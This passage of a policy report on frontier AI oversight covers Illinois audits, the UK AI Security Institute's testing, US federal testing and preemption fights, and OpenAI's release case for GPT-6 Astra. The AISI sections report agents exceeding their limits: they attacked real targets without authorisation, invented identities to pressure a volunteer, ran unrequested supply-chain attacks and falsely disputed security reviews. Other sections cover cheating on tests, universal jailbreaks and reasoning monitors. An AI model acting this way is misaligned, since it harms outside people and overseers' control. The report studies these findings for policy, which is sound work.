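With so few clients, however, auditors would find it harder to stay independent. If three firms audited nine developers, each would have three clients on average, and losing one would mean losing a third of this work. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans fees that depend on the result. A developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. SB 813 will require the state to consider whether an auditor is independent in its operations and management, much as the EU Code does for outside evaluators, but developers do not have to choose an auditor that meets this test.

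It would be better for the state to assign the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so legislators could add the cost of audits to that fee. Developers would still pay, but they could not threaten to hire a different auditor.

### No agreed measure of sufficiency

There is no agreed standard for how good safeguards must be on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. A compliance auditor can work without one, which is probably one reason legislators chose compliance audits. But like SB 53, this choice rewards developers for writing vague frameworks, because an auditor will rarely find a breach of a vague promise. The early RAISE text on specific protocols would have reduced this problem, and Illinois has no equivalent.

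California hopes to develop standards through working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers would benefit from an easy standard. Until a common standard exists, designated auditors can propose their own methods, and developers may prefer the auditor with the least demanding methods. The state could refuse to designate an auditor with poor methods, or withdraw the designation later, if its staff could recognise that the methods were poor.

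An auditor can usefully assess sufficiency without an official limit on risk. Outside reviewers found important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument about scheming without such a limit. They did need a detailed argument to examine, and SB 315 does not require developers to write one.

Auditors could also report the conditions under which the safeguards would be sufficient. For example, an auditor might conclude that the 92% filter is good enough only if the company closes an account after one suspected attack and stops the same person from opening another. The company could then add both measures to its framework, and next year's compliance auditor could check whether it had carried them out.

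## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without power to block a release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models, sometimes without their usual safeguards, but only with the developers' permission. It cannot insist on access or stop a release. An auditor in Illinois, by contrast, will have a legal right to read a developer's documents, but perhaps not to test its model.

AISI is a research organisation inside the British government, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the institute was needed partly because developers' own safety research followed no common standard. It added that only governments could test for national security risks, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

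The government did not set AISI up to approve models. According to the trade association techUK (2024), AISI called its work a "supplementary layer of oversight" and did not intend its results to certify a model as safe or unsafe. Developers would still decide what to release. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, confirmed that AISI "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

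### Access by agreement

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised AISI pre-release access to their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. The promise was voluntary. Computer Weekly reported that by 2024 a Commons committee was concerned about press reports that AISI could not get access to some of the models.

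Access seems to have improved since. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and begun testing safeguards with Microsoft. Some developers also let AISI disable the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The EU Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators similar access where appropriate, but in Britain a developer can withdraw access at any time.

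If a developer refused to share a model, or offered it two days before the launch, AISI could only ask for access or more time. No statute guarantees AISI's right to publish what it learns about an unreleased model, so whether it can publish presumably depends on its agreement with the developer. If AISI thought a model's safeguards were too weak, it could not delay the launch while the developer fixed them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The European Commission, by contrast, can now demand access to a model and order its withdrawal.

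### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI's best-known tests measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. Capture-the-flag exercises test single skills, but a real attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimated that the whole attack would take people 20 hours.

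In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, succeeding in three of ten attempts (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

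A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported. By December AISI had results from a much harder network:

| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, weakly defended) | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
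| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (stronger defences, no planted route in) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower results are more relevant to inability arguments. When Mythos Preview failed there in April, AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck on ordinary office computers in the simulation. If Anthropic had cited the failure as proof that the model was harmless to industry, the argument would have failed about a month later.

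The Last Ones had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI could therefore conclude only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. A high score may also overstate a model's skill, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder cyber range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, and a model must gain administrative control of the research systems. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI. The model's median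 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)).

The result has important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

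But the test was saturated on the day AISI announced the results. AISI plans a version with stricter isolation and with one starting point outside the network and one inside. It also pointed out that an attacker would still have to get past the public models' safeguards and monitoring, which Zero Energy did not test.

### How long safeguards hold

AISI began moving towards safeguards well before its cyber tests saturated. In November 2024 it published the template for inability arguments by Goemans and colleagues. By February 2025 it had published principles for evaluating safeguards, and in May 2025 it added an example of a safety case that relied on safeguards. In 2026 it attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models internally.

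A capability test gives a success rate on a task, whereas for safeguards AISI has often reported how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that this time had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested, and the quality of those safeguards varied widely.

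This is real progress, but several hours is not long for someone planning an attack over months. If an expert charged £100 an hour, ten hours would cost £1,000. Most amateurs would take longer than AISI's specialists, but one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with the rest. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automates part of this work by generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can do the same, hours of expert labour will become a poor measure of protection.

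AISI's measure is also hard to turn into an estimate of risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 malicious attempts a year, the company needed to know what share of attempts its safeguards would stop. To work that out from a figure of ten hours, it would need to know how many attackers would keep trying for that long and how quickly it would notice them.

Safeguards on one company's model may also help for only a limited time. In a July 2026 comparison of cyber skills, AISI found that two leading downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. People can run downloadable models without filters, so AISI has looked for protections that still work on them. In October it reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models. The method was effective, but further training might undo it.

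### Attacks that nobody requested

Most safeguards against misuse are designed to stop people. Partly through an accident of its own, AISI has also found models doing harmful things that no user asked for.

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, with the developers' cyber filters disabled and internet access to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

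AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, so it was AISI's general security monitoring that caught the problem. According to OpenAI, the agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, but AISI had not told them explicitly how they could use the internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed. A public body that switches off safeguards to test a model can put the public at risk, so any law that gave AISI more access should also set standards for containment.

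AISI then used what it had learned from such incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time entirely in simulation. The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the limits of the exercise (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

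Unclear instructions do not fully explain the result. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval.

AISI considered it possible that Astra would try the same thing outside a simulation. But it named the model's awareness of being in a simulation as the main limitation, since Astra might behave differently elsewhere. The cyber classifiers, filters meant to block this kind of activity, were also off, so the 29.2% figure describes the model's behaviour without them. If the classifiers work, the public version should complete such attacks much less often. Repeating the test with them on would give some idea of how much less.

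OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a more favourable result. In the company's own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because AISI measured one serious kind of violation, while OpenAI combined results from many tests. A model can break fewer rules in total while breaking an important one more often. A lower total therefore gives little reason to release a model if the remaining violations are the most serious ones.

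### Did any of these findings change a release?

The clearest effect of AISI's work on a product so far came in 2025, when OpenAI patched the seven universal attacks that AISI had found against ChatGPT agent. OpenAI still decided for itself that the patched version was good enough. It is unknown whether the company would have postponed the launch if AISI had asked.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's safeguards or release schedule because of AISI's results. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, and AISI published its findings on 28 September. AISI had done the testing before the release, so OpenAI may have seen the results in time to act on them.

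AISI's April report on Mythos Preview advised organisations that might be attacked, but did not advise Anthropic on whether to release the model. The Zero Energy results came out about three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. The official advice was again for potential victims, with the NCSC telling British organisations to disconnect old systems they could not monitor and to fix vulnerabilities within hours. This advice is useful, but it leaves the public to adapt to whatever developers decide to sell.

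AISI may have more influence than its publications show. It reports that its access lets it support companies' "safety-related decisions", but a company that delayed a model after a bad result might never mention it, so outsiders cannot count such cases. When AISI publishes nothing about a model, they also cannot tell whether it found nothing, never received the model, or chose not to publish.

### Is voluntary access better?

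Supporters of the arrangement argue that it finds and fixes problems quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company's voluntary agreements led to joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse, and to rapid fixes for the weaknesses found. Computer Weekly reported that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, also defended working directly with developers to find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used".

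The argument from candour is probably stronger. A law that forces a company to hand over a model can hardly make its engineers volunteer where they think the model is weak. AISI describes its access to companies' development methods as privileged, and engineers might become more guarded if AISI could block their product. Another argument concerns timing. The government told UK Parliament in evidence that it had built up expertise first so that it could regulate quickly when things went wrong, and it doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit the technology.

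This system's weakness is that it depends most on the companies with the least reason to cooperate. A developer that expects a bad result can decline the test, and one that dislikes a published finding can offer less access next time. The risk of losing access gives AISI a reason to soften its criticism, although its report on Astra suggests it is willing to embarrass an important partner.

Access can also depend on a foreign government. In July 2026 another Commons committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Like the EU's, a British right of access would be of little use against such restrictions.

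A legal power would help in the more common case of a reluctant company. AISI could keep working by agreement, and the state would need the power only after a company refused. Developers might be somewhat less candid, but a developer that cooperates only while nobody can act on the results gives the public little protection.

Parliament has had trouble getting information too. In a letter to de Zoete, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

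### The debate about a frontier AI bill

The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

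Ministers have since sounded more willing to act. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary", but this promise leaves open whether he thinks a frontier AI law is necessary. The same day, AISI published its first views on good technical practice for developers.

The most detailed proposal came on 18 November from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release (Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with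 evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Significant changes to a model's capabilities or safeguards would require a new assessment.

Under this plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. That would go further than the EU Code, which lets developers set their own limits. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would also partly address the concern about candour, although engineers would know that their remarks might still reach the regulator.

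Ministers would still have to define "acceptable" in terms that AISI could test. For a model that can help make a biological weapon, for instance, they might require that AISI's experts fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours of attacks. The 200-hour limit would be partly arbitrary, and developers might prepare for AISI's usual methods instead of for real attackers. But developers would not have chosen the limit themselves, and AISI already measures something close to it.

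The committee cannot make the government adopt any of this. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He read from a letter in which AISI warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI added that it remained "highly uncertain" about this, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

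Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of his four proposed "guardrails" would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. By early December the government had apparently not introduced a frontier AI bill, so companies could still decline the offer.

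## American federal testing: voluntary agreements and pressure on state laws

The United States also has a government centre that tests frontier models. Like AISI, it needs developers' permission and cannot stop a release. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so developers' duties come mainly from the laws of states such as California and New York. President Trump's administration has tried to get rid of those laws. In June 2026 the administration used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

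### A testing centre on its third name

The centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order by President Joe Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the centre's main role stayed more or less the same.

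It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The second change presumably follows from a September 2026 order in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. These evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" probably serves to exclude more speculative dangers, though taken literally it would also leave out a model that might help a novice make a virus when no test has shown that it does.

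According to the same page, the centre is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This task could conflict with its testing, because publishing evidence that an American model had weak safeguards would give the European Commission a reason to act against that model.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with CAISI.

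The centre's publications include guidance on the statistics of AI tests, a post on models that cheat in those tests, and practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. NIST also lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the centre has assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Anyone can download both models, so the centre could test them without asking their developers. It needs consent to test an unreleased American model, and the public may not see the results, although the centre published its joint tests with AISI in 2024.

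The government has more leverage as a customer. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems during purchasing. An agency can refuse to buy a model if its developer won't allow testing, but the developer can still sell it to other customers.

### Voluntary review under the June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced models, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to set up a review process within 60 days. The process has four steps:

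1. The government develops classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose the partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

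SB 53 and the RAISE Act select models by computing power, whereas this order selects them by capability. It also lets a public official set the threshold, which the EU Code leaves to the developer. But the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that might help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking would not be covered. And because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the tests are saturated.

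The NSA's decision creates no duty under the order. A developer does not have to submit its model, and the order gives the government no power to demand better safeguards if it finds weak ones. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless calls the framework "voluntary in form" and stresses how much machinery it builds. That description is fair, because once the NSA has tests and a procedure for early access, Congress could make the process compulsory with a short law.

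The framework was still confidential in September, when 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that parts might have to stay secret but asked for its standards, requirements and structure. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The secrecy also leaves the public unable to tell whether a reviewed model met any standard.

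### Two models withdrawn after an export order

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the administration intervened against a model already on sale. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. This included foreign nationals in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. An official told CNBC that Lutnick sent the directive, according to Oran's (2026) *Anthropic, ABD'nin güvenlik talimatı sonrası yeni yapay zeka modellerine erişimi askıya aldı*.

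Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, probably because it could not reliably distinguish American users from foreign ones. The company said the government had given no specific details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials believed someone could bypass the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. It had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible, narrow jailbreak.

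Anthropic and the government disagreed about what counts as a failed safeguard. Anthropic had concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, so it did not think a narrow one justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government apparently thought one bypass was enough if it exposed a sufficiently dangerous capability. Either position can be reasonable, depending on what the jailbreak let people do, but there was no published standard that a third party could have used to judge the dispute.

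Other motives are possible. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. When officials give no detailed reasons, outsiders cannot tell how much such a dispute influenced them.

Two days before the directive, Anthropic had said the government should be able to block models with unacceptable risks. But it objected that the directive did not follow principles of fair, fact-based regulation. AISI was running Mythos 5 in July, so access had presumably resumed by then for at least some foreign users.

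No federal body has a general power to require a safety test or to stop a release because a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Under export law, the Commerce Department can restrict who receives a model, and in June such a restriction had nearly the same effect as a recall. The department did not have to show the public, or apparently even the developer, that the remaining risk was too high.

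### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each company promises four layers of control:

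- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same thing.
- **An independent committee of the board** that oversees the controls and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

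The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is close to the compliance audit that Illinois will require, so a company could pass with a weak filter that worked as intended.

The accord is weaker than the Illinois law in one respect, because the audit reports go to the board committee and the companies apparently make no promise to report to officials or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't set up a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. But the accord covers training as well as deployment, and its promise about hacking addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, a kind that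 SB 53's list of reportable incidents largely omits.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It isn't legally enforceable, although its text suggests that turning the steps into law may make sense later. A signatory that breaks a promise could still face legal consequences. California's suit against OpenAI accuses the company of misleading the public about its controls, and a signatory that falsely said it had an independent auditor might face a similar claim.

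### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Trump wrote that the force would keep America in the lead and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael.

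Trump's announcement does not mention testing. The group's charter gives more detail about its work, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's description of the charter. The group will review the risks of AI and how companies currently report breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". It has 120 days to report, or until about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

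No existing authority lets the federal government demand safety evidence before a release. The group could therefore recommend better use of export controls, purchasing or voluntary tests, but proposing a licence would go beyond its reported brief. Clayton has also rejected calls for a pause in development because other countries would continue.

### Preemption and the December 2025 order

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are called preemption. If Congress preempted state rules on frontier models without replacing them, California could no longer use SB 53 to penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework. The framework would again be a voluntary company policy, except where the EU Code or a contract made it binding. New York's reporting duties and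 the Illinois audits would be equally vulnerable to preemption.

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so this one relies on lawsuits and political pressure. The Justice Department has an AI Litigation Task Force to contest state laws, and it has intervened in xAI's case against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

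The task force would need a legal ground to defeat SB 53 in court, and the president's disapproval is not one. It might argue that the law burdens interstate commerce, or that forcing a company to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech. A disclosure law is more vulnerable to the second argument than a rule requiring safeguards would be, because it compels companies to speak. By early December the Justice Department had apparently not sued over SB 53.

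The administration's National Policy Framework also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). For frontier models, this would remove the state duties and leave no regulator to enforce others. A bipartisan draft that circulated in Congress around the beginning of June offered more in exchange, combining a federal framework with temporary preemption of certain state laws. Congress had enacted neither proposal by the November elections.

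### After the midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Congress is now far less likely to preempt state laws, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. The White House prefers a federal ceiling, which would bar states from demanding more.

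SB 53 is still at some risk. Republicans control both chambers of Congress until January and could try to attach preemption to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation, though they would normally need some Democratic votes in the Senate. The election also leaves Order 14365 and the task force in place, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes.

It is less certain whether the new Congress will pass a strong law of its own. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought this much more likely after the vote. He reported on the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with as many as 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto with every member voting.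 Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that only light-touch rules can pass because Trump would probably veto anything stronger. The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that published the piece, would prefer that outcome, but the seat counts support his prediction unless Trump changes his mind.

### Bills to test models or shut them down

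Several proposals would give the federal government powers it lacks. The table follows the descriptions in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and, for Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, in National Law Review:

| Proposal | Status in November 2026 | What developers would have to do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte, Republican) | Introduced in June, 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Report incidents, undergo independent audits, keep assessing safety | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
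| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, Democrat) | Lieu plans to push for it | Keep the technical ability to shut systems down | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat) | Introduced in both houses in September | Pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | A ban on releasing superintelligence |
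| SAFE AI Act (Mark Warner, Democrat) | Part of a policy framework of July | Take part in a process led by NIST to test and verify models | None described |
| Cantwell's framework (Democrat) | A set of six principles | Meet enforceable NIST standards, undergo independent audits before release, report incidents | None described |

None of these is law. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

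The FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of the broader bills because it has support from both parties. Its emergency power would cover models in development and internal use, where the EU's powers are in doubt. But to use it, the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer's admission that it cannot exclude a dangerous capability would hardly establish one, and by the time someone used a jailbreak to start making a weapon, an order might come too late. Lieu's bill would apply even later, only after an incident has happened.

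Sanders and Casar would act earlier, but their ban depends on capabilities that are hard to test. Their definition of superintelligence includes, among other criteria, the abilities to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents arguably showed the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation at Hugging Face. But if a model had to meet every criterion, a dispute over one inconclusive test could decide whether the ban applied.

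Cantwell's plan comes closest to requiring a demonstration of acceptable risk, because an outsider would check each model against an enforceable standard before release. But it would require that demonstration only if NIST's standard limited the risk left after safeguards. If the standard only specified which tests to run, companies would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate committee that handles such bills. In the House she may find an ally in Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator and now proposes independently verified federal safety standards, with fines for violations.

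Congress can also obtain evidence without passing a law. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies may decline for now, but from January the committees will have subpoena power. They could then demand the results of attacks on a developer's safeguards, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to send to any official. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the committees will also question the testing centre about what evaluations it now does and how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence.

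## What developers have published to justify release

Outsiders have to judge a release mainly by what the developer publishes, until a regulator or a congressional committee demands more. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after concluding that it had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. Nineteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it treated as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones. Both companies published system cards, and neither needed a regulator's approval.

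### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks Critical above High, the level that the company had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex in February as a precaution. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal

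On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It also delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

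On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the doubt with a finding that Astra had reached the level. The company's experts had asked the model to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, giving it the source code but no advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but on a build that turned out to lack some of the official version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

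Outside tests supported the finding less clearly. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI deserves credit for not citing these failures to keep the lower rating and avoid restrictions. AISI's later result on Zero Energy, its strongly defended practice network, fits OpenAI's finding better.

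OpenAI began the release on 3 September, two days after confirming the level.

### The case that Astra's safeguards are enough

OpenAI applied the standard it had used for ChatGPT agent in 2025, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considered two ways Astra might cause such harm: a person might misuse the model, or the model might attack something nobody had asked it to attack.

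Against misuse, OpenAI relies on several layers:

1. It trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and it can make the model stricter for accounts that look risky.
2. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which blocks dangerous answers.
3. OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts and can restrict or ban them.
4. Only vetted users get the strongest cyber features.

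OpenAI relies on training to guard against attacks by Astra that no one requested, and on a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step first.

The main published evidence is as follows:

| What OpenAI needs to show | Result | Who tested |
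|---|---|---|
| Astra refuses dangerous cyber requests | It refused 91.5% of a fixed set of jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
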